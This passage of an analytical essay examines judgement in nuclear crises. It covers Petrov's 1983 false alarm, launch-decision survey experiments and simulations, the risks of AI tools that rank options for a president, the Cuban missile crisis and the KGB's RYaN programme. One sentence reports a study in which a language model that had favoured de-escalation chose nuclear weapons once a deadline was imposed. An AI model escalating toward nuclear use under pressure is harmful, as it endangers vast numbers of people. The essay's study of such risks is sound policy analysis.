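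Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the 1983 alarm. If it had, he argues, the most serious step would have been a "preliminary command", which connects the launch system but does not order a launch. Soviet procedure, like Russia's later procedure, was then to wait for nuclear explosions on home soil before launching. So the BBC's statement that retaliation would have been "almost certain" is hard to defend. The military did take the alarm seriously and set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister. Podvig also accepts that Petrov's report helped others to reach the right answer. Petrov judged a difficult case correctly, but his judgment very likely did not prevent a nuclear war.

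Petrov said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others, who had learnt to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, whether the alarm was raised depended on which officer was on duty.

### Korean Air Lines 007

Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet officers had misjudged another ambiguous object. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reports that the Soviets claimed they had mistaken it for a military plane. They had an interest in saying so, but Russia Matters also calls the shooting a mistake.

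The two cases had the same political background. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) recounts that Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had called Reagan insane and a liar. Anyone who argues that intuition protects people in a tense crisis has to explain both nights. Part of the difference may lie in what the officers had learnt to expect. American reconnaissance planes did fly near the Soviet coast, so an air-defence officer could match the airliner to a familiar threat, whereas the satellite crews had only ever seen false alarms. The air-defence officers could also shoot, while Petrov could only make a telephone call, and others could have corrected him.

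In a similar case in 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most technically advanced ships, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahneman and Klein call this a catastrophic failure of expert decision making. The incident helped to bring Klein's research community together, and the Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress.

Officers can also judge a warning correctly and then fail to act on that judgment. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the alarm of 3 June 1980. By one military account, NORAD had assessed the warning as false by 2:40 a.m. Nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer still moved the conference up to a higher level, and two minutes after that the airborne command post of the Pacific forces took off. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the duty officer was making sure everyone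 knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous. He thinks the officers were following their checklists, which did not cover what to do when they distrusted the machine.

### Why near misses can't measure intuition

People know about Petrov and Leonard Perroots because their stories ended well, which makes the two cases a biased sample for judging whether officers have good intuition. Perroots was an American general, and a later official report credited his instinct with keeping a NATO exercise in November 1983 from becoming more dangerous.

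The recorded cases make officers' intuition look more reliable than it is. If a wrong hunch always led to nuclear war, every case in the history books would show a correct hunch, whether officers were right 99% of the time or only half the time. If other people usually catch a wrong hunch before it does any harm, few journalists would go looking for a duty officer who briefly believed a false alarm before headquarters overruled him. Kahneman and Klein make a similar complaint about business books that celebrate leaders who trusted their gut, since many of those successes "owe more to luck than to genius".

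The absence of a nuclear war is evidence of reliable intuition only if each officer's hunch was all that prevented a war. On that assumption, hunches that were right half the time would have had about a one in a thousand chance of getting us through ten alarms, so the hunches were presumably better than that. But if Podvig is right about the layers above Petrov, the hunches weren't the only safeguard, and cautious procedures deserve at least as much credit for the peace as intuition does.

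Even with a complete archive, no one could tell skill from a fixed habit of disbelief, because every known warning of a nuclear attack has been false. To measure the skill, someone would have to test officers on a mix of realistic simulated attacks and faults, without telling them which was which, and count how often they dismissed an attack or believed a false alarm.

Podvig describes a fault in the mid-1970s that sent an automatically generated order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. One centre obeyed. Officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. This is the closest thing to a fair sample in Podvig's account, because it records the wrong response as well as the right ones. An error rate of one in thirty seems respectable, but this was a single event in peacetime, and officers might also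 have disbelieved a real alert order.

### Hemispheres and the gut

Unal and colleagues also write that the left hemisphere of the brain handles analysis and logic, while the right handles hunches and visual pattern recognition. They present this as medical science, but their source is a 1987 article by Herbert Simon in a management journal.

The two hemispheres do differ. Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* notes that the language areas are usually on the left, and that when the connection between the hemispheres is cut, each may lack information that the other has. But in a healthy brain the hemispheres exchange information constantly, and both take part in reasoning and in recognising things, so the brain is not divided into a logical side and an intuitive one. Even Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist who has defended hemisphere differences at length, complains in *Top Brain, Bottom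 Brain* about management jargon based on differences that are "almost entirely fictional". The Chatham House paper's claim is of that type, and a reader can safely ignore it.

The passage on the gut starts from better science. The gut and the brain send each other signals, and psychological stress affects the digestive system. Unal and colleagues cite reviews of this research and admit that much remains to be discovered. Some of the work they cite on stress and gut bacteria comes from animals. None of the cited research shows that the gut helps anyone judge whether a warning is real. "Gut feeling" is a figure of speech, and the National Academies' *Helpful Shortcut or Harmful Bias?* (2026) uses "gut instinct" as another name for fast thinking. An officer whose stomach tightens during an alarm is probably frightened, but the feeling is poor evidence of whether missiles are coming.

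The National Academies suggest that before trusting such a feeling, people ask whether the situation is new or complex, whether a strong emotion points to something missing from the data or is overriding the data, and how bad a mistake would be. These questions are more useful than anatomy. Petrov's situation was new, complex and frightening, so by this test he should have distrusted his intuition and relied on his reasoning. The last question would not have helped him much, since a mistake in either direction could have been catastrophic.

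### What a machine in Petrov's place would have needed

The formulas Meehl reviewed predicted things like college grades and reoffending, where researchers could find out what actually happened. Nobody has such data for nuclear attacks, so his results don't show that a formula should make the whole judgement. A formula can't be based on past outcomes here, just as officers can't learn from them. A program could copy the officers' own judgements, as Goldberg's formulas copied clinicians'. It would give the same answer whoever was on shift, but it would also copy any bias the officers shared. In 1983 a Soviet warning program did make the judgement, and it gave a false alarm its highest reliability rating.

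To do better, the program would first have needed to account for the sun's position. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out of the background, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up in a way that caused such reflections. This was Oko's first autumn in service. A computer could have calculated the hours of risk in advance, but only if someone had thought of the problem. The problem is not limited to 1983. In a hypothetical scenario from RAND, a Russian satellite cannot immediately tell missile launches from gas fires or sunlit clouds.

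The program would also have needed some knowledge of strategy. Petrov's best argument, that nobody attacks with five missiles, came from briefings about American war plans, and no sensor could have supplied it. Adding it as a rule would have been easy but risky, because the program would also have classified as a false alarm the kind of single-missile attack that Russian officers had reason to fear in 1995. An enemy who learned of the rule could also plan around it.

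The hardest part for the program would have been allowing for error in its own result. If the 28 or 29 checks all used the same infrared signal, one misleading reflection could pass them all. Petrov knew how new the software was and was suspicious of the high confidence it reported. A program would need an estimate of how often it goes wrong on signals its designers did not anticipate.

Podvig raises a related worry about modern AI. The officers in 1980 gave considerable weight to a display of random numbers, and he asks what they would have done with a polished assessment from a sophisticated algorithm. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the algorithm had produced the assessment.

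Soviet engineers later changed the software to filter out such reflections. Forden and colleagues report that in 1984 the Soviet Union also apparently began using a satellite high over the Atlantic as a backup, so operators could always see the American missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of which would be free of glare.

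## Choosing a response when a leader has minutes

Once officers report an attack with high confidence, the head of state must decide how to respond. No leader has had to make this decision during a real attack, so the evidence comes from written procedures, a few drills, and experiments in which other people play the leader.

### What an American president would face

The president would decide during the emergency conference call, with the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior military officer) on the line. He would prove his identity with codes on a card he carries, known as the "biscuit". According to the Congressional Research Service, he could also consult allies, though in a surprise attack he probably wouldn't have time.

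The others on the call can only advise the president. General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021 that, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers are required to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Knight-Boyle traces the president's sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council decision. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debate.

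Planners gave the president fewer options, especially moderate ones, for a surprise attack, when he would have the least time to decide. In a December 1977 memo, Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that the responses to such an attack were "limited in number, corresponding to the limited time and information" Carter would have (Brown, 1977). If a crisis built up gradually and more forces were on alert, Carter would also have a broad range of smaller responses.

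Brown was writing after a series of drills code-named Ivory Item. On 6 October 1977, Carter became the first president to take part in one, joining a conference about a simulated surprise attack. The National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024) concludes from declassified documents that he probably authorised a launch of land-based missiles in the drill. The evidence is indirect, partly because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered the military to destroy its records. The drill was also meant to teach Carter the procedure, so he may have given the order only to practise all the steps.

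The National Security Archive's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's memoir on how a senior adviser responded to an alarm he did not know was false. Gates writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning and told that the Soviets had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but said he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets. The Archive links the episode to the alarm of November 1979, which began shortly before 9 a.m. The alarm of June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. and fits the hour better, so someone may have confused the two.

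### How much outsiders know about other states

Outsiders know much less about the other nuclear states. Britain's prime minister decides in advance, without a deadline, what submarine commanders should do if an attack destroys the government, and leaves them the instructions in sealed letters. In France the president decides. India's published 2003 doctrine reserves the decision for a political council chaired by the prime minister, and Pakistan has a committee of civilians and officers. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. China has published very little about who would give the order or how, and Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons.

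These arrangements establish who may decide, but we can infer little from them about how advisers would present the choice. In some countries the leader's temperament may matter more than the procedure. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, expects leaders who face few institutional limits to rely more on instinct, because they do not have to persuade anyone and tend to pick advisers for their loyalty.

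### How the list shapes the choice

A president with seven minutes will mostly choose among options someone else wrote. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tested whether the list of options affects the choice. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 2,957 American adults online, with about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Everyone read a mock news article about a ground war against Iran that the United States would eventually win. Respondents could continue the war or end it sooner by using a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city, which in most versions would prevent all further American deaths.

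The researchers told half the participants that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and the other half that it would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, they told everyone that the military had identified two possible targets and asked them to choose again between the ground war and both strikes.

| Strike the group saw first | Chose it over the ground war | Chose either strike when both were offered |
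|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% (28.2% smaller, 4.0% larger) |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% (34.9% smaller, 5.1% larger) |

In the group that first saw the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose by 12 percentage points once a smaller strike was available. The researchers think this happened because 100,000 deaths seem moderate next to 2 million, and one participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

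Part of the rise needs no such explanation, because someone who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million could consistently reject the first strike and accept the second. In the other group, 31.6% chose the smaller strike when it was the only one offered, which suggests that people who think this way account for about 4 of the 12 points. The remaining 8 points seem to come from having considered the larger strike first, because both groups ended up with the same three options. Each group had more than 1,200 people, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

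The published numbers do not support the claim, made in some accounts, that the result was a decoy effect. In a decoy effect, adding a clearly worse option makes another one more attractive, as when a cinema prices its medium popcorn to make the large look like good value. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* gave this explanation before publication. So did three of the researchers, Post, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*. The real test was the group that started with the smaller strike, where adding the larger strike reduced support for the smaller one from 31.6% to 28.2%. Forty-five people moved up to the larger strike and 36 went back to the ground war, some of them apparently because seeing the two death tolls together made them realize what they were choosing.

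Including an enormous strike in the list of options may not make a smaller one more popular. The risk that it will is greater when a president refuses the enormous strike and an adviser then offers something smaller.

The way advisers describe the benefit also affects support for a strike. In one version of the survey, the nuclear strike cut expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero, and in another it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes saved 8,000 troops, but fewer people supported the second. This fits prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which each additional death carries less weight as the total grows.

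### When doing nothing is not on the list

A president can always decline to launch, but his advisers may not mention that option. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, compared two groups of people. One group could choose only between strikes with different death tolls, while the other could also choose "don't launch". More people declined to launch when the list included that option. Weiner told Scientific American that the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. She thinks such people want to refuse but lack "the presence of mind" to ask for the option when nobody offers it.

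Participants may also have assumed that the experimenter's list of options was complete, while a president should know that his own is not. But listing the option has almost no downside. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente recommend putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format.

A deadline also favours the plans already in the black book, because planners need time to prepare anything else. Mintz, Geva and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making*, point out that earlier studies gave people a fixed list of options from the start, whereas new options appear during real crises. They suggest that people begin by screening the options. If so, the president may already have narrowed the choice when a sensible alternative reaches him in the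 sixth minute.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH), built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit to study the decision under time pressure. Participants are sworn in as president and then learn that missiles are approaching. In IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the crisis lasts 15 minutes, about seven of which are left for the decision itself, and the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

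Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the participants as students at the university and policy professionals in Washington. Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of them launched nuclear weapons, even when warned that the alarm might be false. In The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most players chose an option that escalated the conflict and very few declined to respond. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because a third of the players is more than "very few". They may refer to different groups, or count different things as a response. Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers can check.

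Weiner and Kütt say the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally under attack. The players' explanations are better evidence for this than the launch rate, because in the rational-actor model a player who cared enough about saving the silos could launch without any mistake in reasoning. According to Riles, Weiner found that players fell back on familiar phrases and institutional habits, and protected military assets rather than human lives. A player who says that saving lives matters most and then launches to save missiles has acted against their own stated priority.

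The simulation's main sponsor, Global Zero, campaigns against nuclear weapons and wants to end launch on warning. In Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, Weiner said one aim was to raise awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy. These aims do not make the data wrong. But the designers chose what the advisers say and which options they offer, and the survey experiments suggest that such details affect the result.

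### Willing publics and cautious officials

Surveys have repeatedly found that many Americans would support using nuclear weapons first. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people how the United States should destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. Fewer than one in five preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, but about half did when it was twice as likely. The researchers concluded that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak and depended mostly on their military usefulness.

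Sagan and Valentino's 2017 survey introduced the Iran scenario, with 20,000 American troops at risk. About 56% approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% approved of one that would kill 2 million. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues found less support seven years later. Even with 40,000 troops at risk, 50% chose the smaller strike and 35.9% the larger. The two surveys recruited people differently, so the drop may not mean that attitudes have changed. But much of the support did not depend on large American losses. More than 20% chose a nuclear strike to save 100 troops, and about one in seven did when the article they read gave no number of American deaths and mentioned only political tension over the war.

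Support for a strike also varied greatly between people. Those who gave the most punitive answers to eight questions, including ones about the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who gave the fewest. Republicans supported strikes more than Democrats, but the gap mostly disappeared among equally punitive people. These differences may matter more than the national average because a single president makes the decision.

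Officials in wargames have generally been more cautious. For *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of games played by American policymakers. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a more controlled set of games for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which 580 players formed teams that played a country's leaders in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command, and whether its own command was vulnerable to one. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not push teams into striking first with nuclear weapons. Having a vulnerable command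 also encouraged some teams to automate launch decisions or delegate them in advance.

The studies differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that officials are wiser than the public. Wargame players talk for hours in a group and can propose any response, such as a ceasefire or a blockade, while survey respondents are alone and choose from a short list. Officials in a recorded game also know that their colleagues are watching. A fair comparison would give officials the same questions and the same few minutes as the public.

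Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees. Policymakers became more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a state without nuclear weapons when they were told that the public supported it. The effects were uneven, and on one measure only the British government employees showed a statistically significant change. Still, if officials take some account of public opinion, surveys of the public also provide some evidence about elite decisions.

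Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM, and his coauthors Slovic and McDermott asked military personnel how they would feel after a major attack by an adversary. Of those surveyed, 89% expected to feel a lot of anger and only 29% a lot of fear. Earlier research suggests that anger makes people take more risks, while fear makes them more careful. But a real attack might frighten the respondents more than they expected.

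Surveys and games have no real stakes, so a launch rate of 40% or two-thirds does not predict what presidents would do. Differences between randomly assigned groups are more reliable because the lack of stakes affects both groups. Weiner's finding about the "don't launch" option is therefore more useful than the number of people who launched in her simulation, although real fear could make the effect larger or smaller.

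### Restraint since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral norm has made leaders regard nuclear use as almost unthinkable. The best evidence is that no president used nuclear weapons in the Korean War or the Vietnam War, even though about 36,000 American troops died in the first and 58,000 in the second. In the Iran survey, 40,000 expected deaths were enough for half the respondents to choose the smaller strike.

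Those presidents may have held back out of prudence rather than because of a taboo. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues attribute their restraint partly to the memory of Hiroshima, but also to fear of escalation with the Soviet Union and China and concern about how it would look to bomb another Asian population. A leader who holds back for fear of retaliation might calculate differently against a weaker enemy. Weiner takes surveys of the public as a warning against relying on the taboo, but they are weak evidence about the few people who can order a launch, and the taboo only has to restrain those people.

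A more serious objection is that none of these presidents believed warheads were already on their way. Slovic (2023) suggests that nuclear war may not have happened because no nuclear superpower has faced an existential threat from an adversary. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven says Hart and Goldwater's 1980 inquiry found that the military had never convened a missile attack conference, the kind Carter joined in the drill. The piece reasonably argues from this that people exaggerate how close the false alarms came to war, but it also means that those alarms provide no evidence of how a president would decide in such a conference.

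The taboo might not help much in that situation anyway, because it mainly concerns starting a nuclear war. A president who believes that an attack has begun would see a launch as the retaliation promised under deterrence. Korea and Vietnam are good evidence that presidents show restraint when they have time and nobody is attacking their country with nuclear weapons. The evidence about decisions made in minutes is thin, but it gives no reason to expect restraint. It consists of a drill in which Carter probably launched and a simulation in which most players did.

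### Ranked options and saved minutes

Some commanders would like a machine to help them choose a response. Futurism quotes Schneider as saying she has heard them ask for something that could take "all the results from a war game" and advise them in a crisis.

The designers of a tool that ranks options would decide which options it lists and how it ranks them. If the tool ranks responses by expected deaths and lists only strikes, the smallest strike comes first and looks like the humane recommendation. If the list also included "do not launch," the same rule might put that first. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of options that leave out more creative responses.

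AI could also improve the list of options. If software could draft a workable plan in two minutes, including a non-nuclear one, the deadline would no longer favour the book so heavily. But if a president refused a strike and the tool quickly offered a smaller one, it would repeat the sequence that raised support for nuclear use in the Iran survey.

Saving time has a similar problem, because the president may not use the extra minutes to deliberate. On Blair's timetable, he deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17, and radars confirm the attack by minute 15. If software shortened the warning assessment and the briefing by three minutes, he could deliberate for ten minutes instead of seven. Or he could still deliberate for seven and give the order at minute 14, possibly before radar confirmation, the kind of check that exposed the false alarm of 1979.

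The software cannot determine which of these happens. A rule that no order goes out before the radar report would help keep the extra time for thinking. Without one, advisers worried about losing the silos may press for an earlier launch. Post, Slovic and McDermott want advisers to describe the consequences vividly and argue against the favoured option, and both would be good uses of three extra minutes. The same software could also use up that time by giving the president more to read. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Deadlines may affect the software too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a language model that had favoured de-escalation turned to nuclear weapons once the game enforced a deadline.

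A president considering first use usually has no deadline, so saving minutes is a poor reason to add an AI tool. Post told NTI's *Risky Business* that procedures for such cases could require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council.

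## Reading an adversary during a crisis of days or weeks

A leader with a week to decide can order more photographs, consult allies and wait for a reply to a letter. The hard part is working out what the other side intends, because a country that fears an attack may take the same steps as one that is planning an attack.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Rational deterrence theory holds that two nuclear powers can get through a crisis if each fears the other's weapons enough. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the theory its best-known form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treats a crisis as a kind of bargaining. A threat to begin a nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because the war would also destroy the country that made the threat. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader takes a step that could lead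 to war by accident, such as sending warships to stop another country's ships. The other side can believe in this danger because the war could start without anyone choosing it.

The contest then depends on how much risk each side will accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader would lose 5 by giving way and 100 in a nuclear war. If standing firm carries a 3% chance of war and the rival otherwise backs down, he expects to lose 0.03 × 100 = 3, so he should stand firm. Above 5% he should give way. A rival who would lose 20 by giving way can accept a risk of up to 20%. If both know these figures, the first leader gives way early and the danger stays small. But if he wrongly thinks the rival will accept a risk of only 2%, he will stand firm while the risk climbs towards 5%, expecting the rival to give way at any moment. Ten crises with a 5% risk each would give about a 40% chance of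 at least one war.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, thought that deterrence requires much less of leaders. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) he argued that before a conventional war leaders have to work out who would win, and they often get it wrong. With nuclear weapons they only have to see that their country might be destroyed. Even leaders who reason poorly can see that, and fear will hold them back. The record fits his argument so far, since no two nuclear-armed states have fought more than a limited war.

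However, fear restrains a leader only if he believes that waiting will keep the peace. A leader who thinks an attack is coming anyway may be just as frightened and decide to strike first. So even Waltz's poor reasoner has to judge correctly whether the adversary will attack anyway. McDermott's *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* adds some harder cases, such as a leader who has a painful terminal illness or one who does not believe the other side could retaliate. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in the tense autumn of 1983, was dying at the time and did not start a war, but a single case is weak evidence.

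### How leaders misread each other

The political scientist Robert Jervis collected common errors in how states read each other in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). People tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In September 1962, after the first Soviet missiles had reached Cuba, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles there because doing so would break with past Soviet practice. Refugees had reported seeing missiles, but analysts discounted these reports because many earlier ones had been false.

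John McCone, the head of the CIA, disagreed. He thought the new anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba made sense only if they were there to protect something valuable. McCone was right, but he had begun with a strong suspicion of Soviet motives and might have expected nuclear missiles whatever the evidence, so his being right doesn't prove he had an open mind. Jervis pointed out that nobody can interpret evidence without prior beliefs.

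Jervis also found that people see an adversary as more united and deliberate than it is. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Soviet officers in Cuba had given the order without asking Moscow, but President Kennedy's advisers suspected that Moscow had decided to escalate.

Leaders also assume that their own intentions are obvious, so they fail to see how threatening they look. When Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba, he said it was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had to remind him that the United States had done so.

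The psychologist Irving Janis described a related failure in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so much that they stop voicing doubts or looking at alternatives. The Soviet decision to send missiles to Cuba resembles this. Anastas Mikoyan warned his colleagues in the leadership that the plan was dangerous, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted it, and the group endorsed it unanimously. A general who had visited Cuba assured them that palm trees would hide the missiles. Groupthink is hard to tell from fear of the boss in a case like this, and tests of Janis's theory have had mixed results.

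### The Cuban missile crisis

A U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. He gathered about a dozen advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm), and kept the discovery secret while they met. On the first day nearly everyone assumed the United States would bomb the sites, and they argued mostly about how many other targets to hit.

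Over the next few days a strike began to look worse. George Ball, a senior State Department official, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, favoured a blockade. Late on 18 October Kennedy dictated a note for his own records that opinion had moved from a strike to a blockade. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to bomb, and Bundy went back to favouring a strike the next morning. Two groups then wrote out the case for each option and criticised each other's drafts. On 21 October the general who would have led the air strike told Kennedy that he could not promise to destroy all the missiles. Kennedy announced the blockade the following evening, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

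Janis used the ExComm as his example of a group that avoided groupthink. Eighteen months earlier, many of the same men had approved the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. This time Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, and he had his brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen challenge every proposal. Kennedy later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

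He was more right than he knew. The CIA never confirmed that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, but the Soviet Union had sent about 160, more than half of them for shorter-range weapons that could have hit an invading army. American intelligence estimated that about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but there were more than 40,000. An air strike could easily have led to the invasion that the Pentagon was preparing. Moscow had forbidden its commander to use the nuclear weapons without an order, though probably nothing physical would have stopped him. The ExComm did not know about these warheads or the true number of troops when it turned against a strike, so its deliberation deserves only part of the credit.

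The blockade had dangers of its own. On 27 October American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice charges as a signal to surface. The Pentagon had told Moscow what the signal meant, but the submarine's officers apparently never heard about it. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to get the torpedo ready. Then Savitsky calmed down, or another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Orlov is the main source for this story, and the captain of another submarine on the same mission doubted it. Even so, the American signal to surface sounded like an attack to the men inside.

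Schelling's theory fits the outcome well. Kennedy took a step that left something to chance, both leaders became frightened, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. But under the theory, when a leader should give way depends on the size of the risk, and neither leader could have said whether it was 1% or 20%, because neither knew what had happened on the submarine B-59.

The end of the crisis also depended on a reading of Khrushchev. He had publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy doubted that he would settle for less. Thompson, who knew Khrushchev personally, thought he mainly needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade. He also secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey, which was perhaps his most important concession. The ExComm's deliberations usually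 get the credit for the outcome, but Kennedy arranged the secret promise with only a few advisers because much of the ExComm had argued against such a trade. Nobody knows whether the promise not to invade would have been enough by itself, as Thompson's reading suggested.

### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB (the Soviet intelligence and security service), told a KGB conference that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He made finding signs of such an attack the service's top priority. The operation became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYaN, which adds the word for "surprise".

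The main American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990, declassified in 2015), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the president on intelligence from outside the agencies. The Board thought that Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid. Yet two months after his speech, Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Simon Miles quotes the East German record in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Andropov may have changed his mind or exaggerated to one of his audiences.

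In February 1983 the KGB told its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. Its lists of warning signs included unusually full government car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Officers also had to watch the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

Most of the officers who worked on this in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent what Moscow wanted. One reported a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters singled out the report for praise. The London station also cabled Moscow a newspaper story about an exercise at Greenham Common, an English base for American cruise missiles, and marked it "of strategic importance". The Board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried.

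Under Bayes' rule, a report of a blood drive should barely change the estimated odds of an attack, because blood drives are about as likely in a peaceful year as before a war (a likelihood ratio close to 1). But if an analyst in Moscow treats each report as slightly alarming, with a ratio of 1.5, ten reports multiply those odds by about 58.

### The KGB's computer model

The KGB also had a computer model, which the Board calls by the same name as the reporting campaign. Military and economic specialists developed it in the mid-1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. It contained about 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning committee supplied classified figures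 on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

The program gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, is said to have received monthly reports.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
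| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the model's score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a partly blacked-out claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling that low. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the scores, and wrote that the model's influence on Politburo thinking was "not clear".

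Some KGB officials had hoped that new technology would gradually raise the model's score, but it fell instead, so the results did not simply reflect what the model's makers expected. The Soviet economy was falling behind, so the model was probably right that the country's relative strength was declining.

A score of 45 meant that the Soviet Union was weak. KGB analysts read it as a warning only because they already assumed that an America with decisive superiority might launch a surprise attack. Nothing in the Board's description suggests that any input could have tested that assumption, although the Board did not know the individual items. There was some evidence against it, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

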